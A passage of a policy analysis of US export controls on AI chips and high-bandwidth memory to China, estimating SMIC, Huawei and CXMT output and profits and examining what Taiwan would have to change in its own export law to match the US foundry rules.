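The ban did China little harm because Samsung and SK Hynix sold equivalent chips. A US control on all three companies would remove that alternative, and Beijing could hardly retaliate by refusing their memory as well. It would have to retaliate elsewhere, as it has done effectively before. Feith testified that Washington shelved its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened retaliation. That rule affected companies the United States had already blacklisted, whereas a DRAM control would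 affect nearly every electronics manufacturer in China. Samsung and SK Hynix also have large memory plants there.

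## Would the controls slow China's AI chip production, or build up its own suppliers?

Bans on foreign foundry services and memory slow China's AI chip production only where Chinese factories cannot make the same products. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips and CXMT makes ordinary DRAM in large volumes, but CXMT has barely begun to make HBM. China's AI chip production therefore still relies on foreign memory, much of it bought before the 2024 controls. It is harder to tell whether the controls have also strengthened SMIC and CXMT, because memory makers everywhere have had a record year in 2026.

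### SMIC's 7-nanometre output

Estimates of China's advanced wafer production differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated, in figures they called conservative, that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026 Nikkei's sources put the total for all Chinese companies at less than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The companies were aiming for 100,000 within one or two years.

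Idle machines probably don't explain the gap. SMIC's factories as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). Nikkei's sources may have defined "advanced" more narrowly, or some of the capacity Patel and colleagues counted may not have been working yet.

In April 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, instead counted lithography machines. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024. Immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, and SMIC uses them for multipatterning. Chinese buyers took about 70% of the machines, or roughly 90. Each can expose at most about 2.4 million wafers a year. Fedasiuk and Torres concluded that these machines could support several million 7-nanometre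 wafers a year.

Their own inputs give a lower figure. A 7-nanometre chip needs about 80 exposures, and a dozen of those have to be repeated two to four times, which makes roughly 92 to 116 in all:

90 × 2.4 million ÷ 116 ≈ 1.9 million wafers

90 × 2.4 million ÷ 92 ≈ 2.3 million wafers

That total assumes that the machines never stop and that none of them went to makers of older chips or DRAM. On the other hand, a factory can print the simpler layers on cheaper machines. A quarter of the total would still be about 500,000 wafers a year, or 42,000 a month, close to the 45,000 a month that Patel and colleagues estimated. One year's purchases of lithography machines were therefore probably enough for SMIC's present 7-nanometre production, which is limited instead by yield and other equipment.

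### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one. If defects fall at random on the wafer, then:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

Epoch AI illustrated this with a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. If 70% of those dies work, about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same process would. The table applies the same defect rate to Huawei's AI chips. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400.

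| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |

Huawei's 950 has less computing power than its 910C (about 8,000 TPP against 12,500), but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

The 70% starting point is Epoch AI's assumption, but it looks reasonable because the result for the 910C is close to the 16 working dies per wafer that CSIS reported for early 2025. Morgan Stanley was more optimistic, expecting a 30% yield on AI chips by the end of 2025 and about 7,000 wafers a month for them. Those numbers deserve little weight, because Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took them from a snippet of the bank's report that somebody posted on social media.

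Figures for 5 nanometres are even less certain. Fedasiuk and Torres cited estimates that SMIC's process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. They did not say whether the extra cost is per wafer or per working chip. If it is per wafer, and 80% of TSMC's dies work, a working die costs SMIC nearly six times as much, rather than 40% to 50% more.

SMIC may not be selling a true 5-nanometre chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process and classed it as third-generation 7-nanometre technology, about as dense as TSMC's 6-nanometre process. A teardown is better evidence than a process name or an anonymous source, so claims that SMIC currently makes 5-nanometre chips warrant caution.

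How scarce SMIC's wafers are depends on which capacity estimate is right. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. At the yields in the table, that would take about 11,000 wafers a month if 80% of the packaged chips work and SMIC makes all the dies. This is less than a fifth of the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for in 2026. But it is more than half of Nikkei's figure for the whole country, which would leave little capacity for phones and other chip designers.

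The second case would fit the argument in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate constraint than design skill. Liang and Li compared capacity with design skill, not memory, so their argument doesn't contradict the view that HBM is scarcer still. Which is scarcer, SMIC's capacity or HBM, affects whether a foundry ban would reduce China's chip supply now or mainly once its designers have enough HBM.

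### CXMT's DRAM and HBM

There is more agreement about CXMT, partly because it had to publish a prospectus for its stock market listing in July 2026. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) used the company's filings and their own model of the memory market in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. They estimated in June that CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would reach 350,000 by the end of 2026 and 500,000 by the end of 2028. Morgan Stanley also forecasts 500,000 for 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

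Wafer counts overstate CXMT's output relative to its competitors', because it gets less memory from each wafer. Daniel Kim of Macquarie estimated in October that its ordinary DRAM process produces about 65% as much memory per wafer as the best processes. Wang and colleagues calculated that a bit of DDR5 costs CXMT over 30% more to make than it costs the three leaders. CXMT says its newest process, in mass production since September, gets at least 50% more dies from a wafer than the previous one. As of November, TechInsights had not analysed that process.

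HBM is a much smaller business. Wang and colleagues estimated that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to it at the end of 2025, and expected 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. They modelled an overall yield of roughly 25% for eight-layer HBM3 stacks, with about 35% of the memory dies working and about 70% of the stacks surviving assembly.

Sources quoted by Reuters in October put CXMT's yield for HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT reports quarterly profit after Asia's biggest IPO this year* (2026). CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. In tests, its HBM3E chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), which also noted that the HBM figures rest largely on anonymous reporting.

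CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM, because ordinary DRAM gives it more bits per wafer and in 2026 also earned a higher margin. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in CXMT's prospectus, and they forecast growth in HBM mostly because they expect the Chinese government to push for it. The world shortage of ordinary DRAM is delaying Chinese HBM, and a fall in DRAM prices could speed it up.

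### Seven million dies or seven million stacks?

AI Frontiers projected in February 2026 that Chinese manufacturers would produce about 7 million HBM "dies" during the year, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 AI chips with roughly the performance of Nvidia's H100. It assumed eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield, and stressed that the estimate was highly uncertain. The calculation works only if "dies" means finished stacks:

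7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500 chips

A stack of HBM3 contains at least eight memory dies. Seven million dies would make only 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips.

Reading the figure as stacks fixes the arithmetic but requires an implausibly high number of wafers. About 520 HBM3 dies fit on a wafer. At the yields that Wang and colleagues modelled, about 183 of them work, enough for 23 stacks, of which 16 survive. Seven million stacks would therefore take about 36,000 wafers a month throughout the year, more than CXMT is supposed to reach even in December.

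If CXMT's HBM capacity grows steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, it would process about 210,000 wafers and produce 3.4 million stacks. But Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so only wafers started by about July would end up in chips finished in 2026. That cuts the total to about 1.8 million stacks. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports a similar forecast of 2 million, which SemiAnalysis made in September 2025.

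| Estimate of China's HBM for 2026 | Stacks | Chips with eight stacks, at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers, if "dies" means stacks | 7 million | 612,500 |
| AI Frontiers, if "dies" means dies | 0.9 million | 77,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 2 million | 175,000 |
| Built up from the June 2026 capacity and yields | 1.8 million | 158,000 |

The last two rows both start from SemiAnalysis's research, so they are not fully independent. Even so, about 160,000 to 175,000 is a better estimate than 600,000 for how many chips like the 910C Chinese HBM could support in 2026. The same memory would make more chips in newer designs. The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 for memory-heavy work, needs only four stacks, so the same supply would make twice as many.

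### What Huawei's 2026 chips depend on

Epoch AI modelled Huawei's production for the year by matching each chip to a source of memory. Its total of 1.5 million chips agrees with Huawei's own expectation, as reported by The Wall Street Journal.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not true HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
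| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile. Only 16% use Chinese HBM. The other half use slower memory, which limits the 950PR mainly to processing a user's prompt before the model starts to answer.

That half of the estimate is the most open to dispute. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own HBM. Epoch AI inferred that it is closer to the LPDDR used in phones, because the chip's bandwidth is modest and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei has already found a partial way around the HBM control, though with half the 910C's memory bandwidth. If the memory is HBM, somebody in China is making far more of it than the estimates for CXMT allow.

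Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, measured by peak speed. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, or reach about 3% that year if measured by memory bandwidth. The forecast also relies on Wang and colleagues' figures for CXMT's HBM wafers, so an error in those figures would affect both estimates.

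### What the effectiveness studies measure

Supporters of the controls treat numbers like these as proof that the policy works. McGuire made the same case in testimony in 2025 and attributed most of China's progress to foreign machines it could still buy. Fedasiuk and Torres agree, and put China's capacity at 1% to 2% of the American-led chip industry's. Epoch AI concluded that the controls had not stopped Huawei but had made competing "far harder, slower, and more expensive".

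The critics mostly measure something other than China's chip production. Gupta, Walker and Reddie argued in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) that Chinese companies were getting round the hardware limits with better software. Their main example was Tencent, which used Nvidia's H20 for a large language model called Hunyuan-Large. The paper covers 2024, before the H20 needed a licence. It is about making good models with limited chips, and does not show that China could make the chips.

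*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measures forks, which are copies of a software project that developers make to change it. Around major US policy announcements, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

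Jin and colleagues claim only to have found an association. ChatGPT launched seven weeks after the October 2022 controls and set off a rush into language models everywhere, although that alone would not explain why the Chinese response was larger. Their study has no data on chip production, but it is relevant to whether fewer chips mean weaker AI. It suggests that Chinese developers can offset some of the shortage by sharing models and making them more efficient to run.

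Rhodium Group's claim that the controls fed China's drive for self-reliance is the one that directly concerns suppliers, and Chinese state media make it too. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026) cites SMIC's third-quarter profit, more than double that of a year earlier, as a sign that years of controls had sped up the growth of an independent industry. Profits are weak evidence for this, as CXMT's results show.

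### Where CXMT's profits came from

CXMT earned a net profit of 132 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after losing 5.3 billion yuan in the same period of 2025. Its third-quarter profit alone exceeded the losses it had accumulated over nearly a decade. If the controls were building up Chinese suppliers, one would expect the effect to show up in CXMT's profits.

Prices account for most of the change. In the first quarter CXMT shipped 11% more memory than in the previous one, measured in bits, while its average price rose by 57%, according to Wang and colleagues. The price had already risen by 63% and 68% in the two quarters before that:

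1.63 × 1.68 × 1.57 ≈ 4.3

CXMT's revenue for the quarter was $7.3 billion and its operating margin was about 70%, so its operating costs were about $2.2 billion. At spring 2025 prices, the same chips would have sold for about $1.7 billion, and CXMT would have lost around $500 million. Part of the rise in the average price came from selling better products, so this calculation somewhat overstates the effect of the shortage. But even if prices for the same product had only tripled, CXMT's profit at the old prices would have been about $200 million instead of $5.1 billion.

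SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had higher operating margins than CXMT in the same quarter, at 73%, 81% and 84%, and none of them benefits from a protected Chinese market. CXMT doesn't have much protection either, since foreign companies can still sell ordinary DRAM in China, and it charged 5% to 10% less than they did. CXMT attributed its results to AI demand, tight world supply and rising prices, as well as better production, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026).

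The controls may have a smaller effect. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told The Korea Times that Beijing's instructions to state-backed buyers, and Chinese companies' fear of losing foreign supply, were helping local memory makers. American policy presumably contributes to that fear. Its effect should appear in shipment volumes, which are growing much more slowly than profits. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of world DRAM shipments to rise from 9% in 2025 to 12% in 2027.

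CXMT's profits now pay for its expansion, whatever caused them. The company held 285 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, up from 52 billion nine months earlier. Its operations brought in 255 billion yuan over those nine months, about four times as much as its listing, which raised 58 billion yuan according to Reuters or 66.6 billion according to The Korea Times. The second figure is almost exactly 15% higher, probably because it includes the extra shares that underwriters may sell, which usually amount to 15% of an offering.

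The controls are more likely to have caused growth at SMIC than at CXMT. Chinese customers who can no longer use TSMC have no other source of 7-nanometre chips, and SMIC has raised its prices. Yet SMIC's co-chief executive said the surge in demand came mostly from products other than processors, such as power-management chips. Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry known for older technology, was running at 102.8% of capacity. SMIC's gross margin in the third quarter was 29.9%, compared with 89.5% at CXMT. If the controls have given SMIC a captive market, it has earned much less from it than CXMT has from a shortage.

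### How to tell the two explanations apart

China began building up its chip industry well before the broad controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and the city of Hefei put up 80% of the money for CXMT's first phase in 2016. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, though earlier pressure from the Dutch ban on extreme ultraviolet machines and the first measures against Huawei and SMIC may have contributed to that.

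If the controls caused the catch-up, investment would have risen above its earlier path after each round, and risen more in the products Washington restricted than in those it left alone. So if China has expanded as fast in ordinary DRAM and older chips as in AI chips, the controls explain little of the expansion.

China's two big memory makers offer a rough comparison, because YMTC is on the Entity List and CXMT is not. YMTC earned 33.4 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice its profit for all of 2025. It trails the leaders by about one generation in storage chips, while CXMT trails by about two in DRAM. The listing didn't destroy YMTC, but the comparison can't show whether YMTC would be more advanced without it, because storage chips and DRAM need different machines and the price boom has helped both companies.

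Even after Washington opened the way to H200 sales, Chinese technology executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence in June planned to raise the share of their AI chip budgets spent on local products from 30% to 46% over the next year. Industry observers quoted by Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, expected substitution to continue whether Washington tightened or relaxed its policy. This counts against the hope that American sales would soon weaken China's drive for independence. It does not show whether the controls started that drive, because the government would behave the same way whether it had always meant to be independent or had been permanently alarmed by the controls.

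Chinese buyers' choices once DRAM is plentiful again would be more useful evidence. If Alibaba and Xiaomi stay with CXMT even when Samsung offers better or cheaper memory, security and state policy must be driving their choice, and interviews or procurement records might show how much of that is a response to US rules. If they go back to Samsung, the shortage was the main reason they bought from CXMT.

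The other thing to observe is what factories buy when they have a choice. AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, had record orders in the first nine months of 2026, about 60% of them from memory manufacturers. A breakdown by production line would help explain this demand. If factories are buying Chinese machines for lines that may still import American ones, that would suggest they are responding to policy or fear of future controls. If they are buying them only for restricted lines, that would suggest the controls themselves created the market.

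### Why everything depends on the machines

A foundry ban sends orders to SMIC, and an HBM ban sends them to CXMT. If those companies can keep buying equipment, the bans lose their effect over time.

China's planned expansion of advanced chip production would make up for much of the supply lost from TSMC. Replacing Huawei's Sophgo dies would take about 181,000 SMIC wafers at early-2025 yields. If China raised its advanced output from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, the extra capacity could replace them in a little over two months. Nikkei's sources described this increase as an aim, and aims in this industry often slip, but even half the increase would make TSMC's refusals much less important.

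The same is true of HBM. If CXMT expands as Wang and colleagues expect, its HBM lines will average about 77,000 wafers a month in 2028. At the current poor yield of 16 stacks per wafer, they would produce almost 15 million stacks that year, more than the stockpile of 13 million from 2024. Better yields would raise the figure.

Controls can also limit the use of machines China already has. A stockpiled HBM stack works without help from its maker, but a lithography machine needs specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides in China. Fedasiuk and Torres want Washington to persuade the Dutch government to stop this servicing, to restrict machines by what they can do instead of by the buyer's stated use, and to presume denial of export licences for all of China. Congress has taken up part of this in the MATCH Act. Stopping the servicing looks like the most valuable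 of the three measures, because it is the only one that would affect the several hundred older lithography machines already there. ASML, a Dutch company, would bear most of the cost, and SMIC has an incentive to train its own technicians in the meantime.

Controls aimed at known advanced factories tend to come late, as Hua Hong's case shows. Reuters' sources said the group could now make 7-nanometre chips and would reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026). In April 2026, the US issued letters covering tool supplies to Hua Hong, but such letters bind only the companies that receive them and don't affect machines already delivered. A factory can also switch some of the equipment it bought for ordinary chips to advanced ones before anyone outside knows.

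A country-wide limit based on a machine's capabilities would avoid this problem, but it would also cover many factories that will never make an AI chip. This would be expensive for equipment makers. ASML's sales to China in 2024 were nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue.

### Should BIS list CXMT?

Adding CXMT to the Entity List would extend the existing limits on American equipment from its advanced lines to the whole company. Supporters include AI Frontiers and SemiAnalysis, and their case has become stronger in 2026 because CXMT has 285 billion yuan in cash and can pay for any machine that suppliers are allowed to sell it.

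Timing also favours listing CXMT soon, because each month of delay lets it acquire more machines that a listing could no longer block. CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to one analysis that AI Frontiers cited, so a listing would take a year or more to affect its output. Its new Shanghai factory, which is to include HBM lines, began installing tools in the second half of 2026 and should reach volume production in 2027.

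The main argument against listing CXMT is the DRAM shortage. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to add capacity for about 85,000 wafers a month in 2026, compared with 60,000 for SK Hynix, 30,000 for Micron and 15,000 for Samsung. CXMT would account for 45% of the four companies' new capacity, or about a third after adjusting for its lower memory output per wafer. Cutting off the largest source of new DRAM during the shortage would raise prices for everybody, including American buyers who don't use CXMT chips.

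But the delay before a listing takes effect weakens that objection. The three foreign companies plan to add far more wafers by 2028, which would reduce CXMT's share of the four companies' new wafers to about 20%. Wang and colleagues expect the shortage to last until about 2028, so a listing in early 2027 would have most of its effect as the shortage eased.

A second objection is that a listing would shift CXMT's orders to Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC. It would, though Khawaja said those companies are held back by patents, long trials in customers' factories and the need for machines that run reliably for years. Money from CXMT would help with the trials and the reliability. How much the toolmakers would gain depends mostly on whether Japanese companies keep selling to CXMT. Tokyo Electron gets about 45% of its revenue from China. If it stays in the market, CXMT has less reason to accept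 inferior Chinese machines, but the listing also has less effect on CXMT's HBM.

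## What would Taiwan have to change in its own rules?

When TSMC refuses an advanced chip order from a Chinese designer, it is following American law. Taiwan's own export law would allow most of these orders. The Taiwanese government promised in 2026 to add AI chips to its controls, but it has said little about the customer checks central to the US foundry rules.

### Two lists

Taiwan controls exports through the *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), which the Ministry of Economic Affairs administers. Under Article 13, a company needs a permit to export strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), and it must truthfully declare what they are for and who will use them. The ministry decides which goods count as SHTC and which places are "restricted regions", and it can change either by publishing a notice, without a vote in the legislature.

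Taiwan does not belong to the international agreements from which most countries take their control lists. In 2009 it adopted the European Union's list of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*, and it adds items of its own. In February 2026 these included quantum computing and the process technology for gate-all-around transistors, which the newest chips use, according to 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News group. But the list has no equivalent of 3A090, the US entry for AI chips, as Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, pointed out at a legislative hearing on 2 November, 聯合新聞網 reported.

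A company needs a permit to send anything to the recipients named on a second list, even if the goods are not on the first list or are sold through a third party. The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* warned that this requirement could cover USB drives. The ministry added 601 names in June 2025, including Huawei and SMIC. It added 279 more that September, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation*. In June 2026 it added another 265 and removed 13, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Reportedly Mulls Tighter AI Chip Export Rules on China Beyond Huawei* (2026). By November the list had more than 11,660 names.

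### Why smuggling AI chips is not an export crime

The penalty for shipping without a permit depends on the destination. An exporter that ships to a restricted region faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$95,000). For other destinations, the exporter faces only an administrative fine with the same maximum, although the authorities can also suspend the company's foreign trade for up to a year or cancel its registration.

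Taiwan treats China as a restricted region for only 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment, such as lithography and etching machines. Before 2012, the restriction covered every item on the goods list. Shih (2012), in *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list*, reported that the government dropped the prison terms for other goods after repeated requests from Taiwanese companies. Officials argued that the major economies did not treat China like Iran or North Korea, and that stricter rules would put Taiwanese firms at a disadvantage.

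Other listed goods going to China still needed a permit after 2012, which Taiwanese politicians often leave out. In July 2026 Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), contrasted the 12 kinds of equipment controlled for China with a list of more than ten thousand items for other restricted places, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency. The comparison is accurate for exports that can lead to prison, but it understates how many goods need a permit to go to China.

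Taiwan's rules therefore have two gaps on AI chips. The chips are not on the goods list, so an exporter needs no permit to send them to an unlisted Chinese company. If the ministry added them to the list and changed nothing else, an illegal shipment to China would still bring only an administrative penalty. An export suspension would hurt TSMC far more than the fine, since its 2024 revenue averaged about $7.5 billion a month. But Article 31 lets a suspended exporter complete deals it had already made, if the authorities verify them.

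Prosecutors have had to use other laws. In May 2026 Taiwan made its first known arrests of suspected chip smugglers, on charges of falsifying documents, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align with US* (2026). Investigators suspected the group had already sent at least one batch of servers to Hong Kong through Japan. Taiwan's Public Television Service reported in November that prosecutors in Keelung have charged eight people over AI servers made by the American company Super Micro.

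### A Chinese order at TSMC today

| Order to TSMC in Taiwan | Taiwanese permit | US licence |
|---|---|---|
| 28-nanometre controller for an unlisted Chinese designer | No | Normally no |
| 16-nanometre television chip for the same designer | No | Yes, since November 2026 |
| 7-nanometre AI die for the same designer | No | Yes, normally refused |
| Any chip for Huawei | Yes, since June 2025 | Yes |

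Taiwanese law adds an obstacle only in the last row, and that obstacle came late. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei almost five years before Taiwan put Huawei on its own list, and TSMC's halts in 2024 and 2026 also followed American orders or rules.

The recipient list would also have applied to the Sophgo order if Huawei had been on it at the time, because Huawei was the final user. But TSMC would have had to know that. Taiwan requires exporters to declare the end user only when they need a permit, and a die for an unlisted designer does not need one. The ministry would therefore not have seen a false statement to TSMC about who the chips were for.

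The ministry treats foundry controls mainly as an American matter. On 17 November it said that Taiwanese chip and server makers work to their customers' orders, and that the American customer would apply to BIS for any licence, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026). That fits an Nvidia order, but when TSMC makes a phone processor for a Chinese designer, there is no American customer and TSMC needs the licence.

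### Factories and trade secrets

Two other sets of rules protect Taiwan's chip industry, but neither restricts the sale of chips. One covers investment. According to SemiWiki, the ministry limits what Taiwanese companies may make in mainland China, including some kinds of chip manufacturing. Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* described TSMC's plants in China as several generations behind its best ones. The government has dropped a rule that kept all of TSMC's foreign production one or two generations behind. The largest opposition party, the Kuomintang, wants tighter oversight of chip investment abroad. Yih's *The Case Against the Proposed Chip Security Act in Taiwan* (2026) criticised the idea for drawing legislators into private investment decisions. None of these measures would limit TSMC's choice of customers.

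Taiwan's National Security Act protects technology from theft, so it doesn't apply when a Chinese designer buys a finished die, even if the die goes into a weapon. The Act covers 22 "national core key technologies", including some for semiconductors (Taipei Times, *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison*). Anyone who steals trade secrets about them for certain foreign interests faces three to 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million (Tsai, *Taiwan blends semiconductor innovation and regulation to stay ahead*). In April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer from the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years for stealing TSMC's data.

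### What the government has promised

The main commitments are in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Taiwan and the United States signed on 12 February 2026. It cut the American tariff on Taiwanese goods from the 20% that President Trump first imposed to 15%, according to the WTO Center's *US, Taiwan finalise deal to cut tariffs, boost purchases of US goods*. The agreement needed approval from Taiwan's legislature, where the opposition has a majority.

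Lin (2026), in *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, went through its export-control clauses. Article 5.2 commits Taiwan to:

- adopt further measures against the diversion of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing products to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran;
- align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule for semiconductors;
- create controls on unlisted goods for reasons other than weapons of mass destruction, and control technology that moves without any physical goods;
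- cooperate with Washington in restricting Taiwanese dealings with organisations on several US blacklists, including the Entity List.

None of these commitments covers how a foundry checks its customers, so Taiwan could meet them all and still have no equivalent of the approved or authorised designer.

In June, Bloomberg reported that the government was considering a ban on unlicensed AI chip sales to any customer in China. A person familiar with the talks expected a threshold based on processing power, like the US one, but said Taipei had not decided how far to follow US policy. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said a week later that amendments were under way but needed the agreement of other ministries, according to TechNews. On 1 July, Kung also promised to review the 12 kinds of equipment and add to them if necessary.

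Kung was more definite in October but would not give a date. The government would put AI servers and cutting-edge chips on the controlled list, and sending them to China without permission would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of US trade deal*.

On 2 November the ministry confirmed that it planned to keep Taiwan's rules consistent with the US foreign direct product rule. Officials said advanced chips and computing products would come first and machine tools later, 聯合新聞網 reported.

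That day's hearing was about a bill from DPP legislators, the only one of these changes with a published text. The bill would require a permit to send "specific" integrated circuits, key wafer materials, parts and manufacturing equipment to China. Violators, including those who send the goods through a third country, would face up to ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, according to 聯合新聞網. The ministry would still have to specify which chips need a permit. It said it respected the legislators' initiative but preferred to use its existing powers.

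In early December the ministry was still studying the controls and consulting companies, NOWnews reported. It does not appear to have published a draft.

### What it could mean to mirror the US rule

Taiwan does not need a foreign direct product rule for chips made in Taiwan, because it can already block the export of any of them. Its promise to align with the American rule could therefore mean two things.

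The narrower meaning is that Taiwan would control the same chips, for the same destinations and buyers, as the American rule does. The ministry could do much of this by notice. The literal meaning is that Taiwan would claim authority over goods made abroad with Taiwanese technology. For example, TSMC makes 16-nanometre chips at its factory in Nanjing. If a Chinese television company orders chips there, the US rule applies because the factory uses American equipment. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act doesn't cover the order because it applies to exports and imports, and these chips never leave China.

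The ministry's wording about keeping its regulations consistent with American ones suggests the narrower meaning, which would be much easier to enforce because Taiwan can inspect a factory in Hsinchu but not one in Nanjing. The narrower version would still leave out the 16/14-nanometre presumption, because that is a rule for classifying chips and is separate from the foreign direct product rule.

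### What matching the foundry rules would take

| Element of the US rules | Announced in Taiwan? | Could the ministry do it by notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for AI chips | Yes, without a threshold or date | Yes |
| Prison for unlicensed shipments to China | Yes, without a date | Yes, up to five years |
| Presumption for chips at 16/14 nanometres or below | No | Probably, as a category of goods |
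| Approved and authorised designers | No | Probably |
| Check on the customer's owners | Only in the legislators' bill, as a list of names | Partly |
| Dies packaged abroad | Partly, as measures against diversion | Partly |
| Deliveries inside Taiwan | No | No |
| Technology and software without physical goods | Yes, as an aim | No |

The answers in the last column follow from the wording of the Act, and Taiwanese courts could read it differently.

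#### The threshold

Taiwan could most simply copy the American numbers, starting at a TPP of 4,800. It would be harder to decide how to treat sales that BIS has already approved, since a Taiwanese list starting at 4,800 would subject an approved H200 sale to a second review. The ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) provide a partial model for avoiding this. They require a company that re-exports imported goods to submit the original exporting country's approval if that country requires one. The ministry could accept a BIS licence in the same way for chips made in Taiwan.

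Kung did not mention memory. Taiwan makes little HBM, but its companies package a lot of it, and the HBM that SemiAnalysis traced to China in early 2025 went through the Taiwanese firms Faraday and SPIL. Putting HBM on the list, including HBM packaged with a processor that serves little purpose, would let Taiwanese prosecutors investigate that kind of trade themselves.

#### The 16/14-nanometre presumption

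A Taiwanese prosecutor could not rely on a presumption as easily as BIS does, because the state must prove every part of a crime, including that the goods were on the export control list.

The ministry could avoid the difficulty by redefining the controlled goods as any logic die made at 16/14 nanometres or below for a designer with its headquarters or parent in China, except chips the ministry has cleared. A court could use factory records to establish which process was used. The February notice on gate-all-around technology is a partial precedent. It defines a controlled item by manufacturing process, but it covers only the know-how for making the chips.

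Like the American version, this one would wrongly cover television chips. Taiwan could not fix that alone, because TSMC would still need the US licence unless BIS also exempted small 16-nanometre chips.

#### Designers the government trusts

Taiwan has a recipient list that names companies to avoid, but no list of trusted designers. The ministry could create one, starting from BIS's list of approved designers, which already includes the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek. Referring directly to the BIS list would be less safe, because Taiwanese law would change whenever BIS added or removed a name, without Taipei having a say.

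Taiwan already offers a type of permit that would keep the paperwork manageable. Exporters with a government-recognised compliance programme can get a single permit that lasts three years and covers many countries, buyers and end users, whereas an ordinary permit lasts six months. TSMC could use the three-year permit to ship to Nvidia and other trusted customers, and apply separately for unfamiliar ones.

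The easiest change would be to require foundries to send the ministry the quarterly reports on authorised designers that they already send BIS. Taiwan would then see TSMC's orders from new design companies within months.

#### Owners and deliveries inside Taiwan

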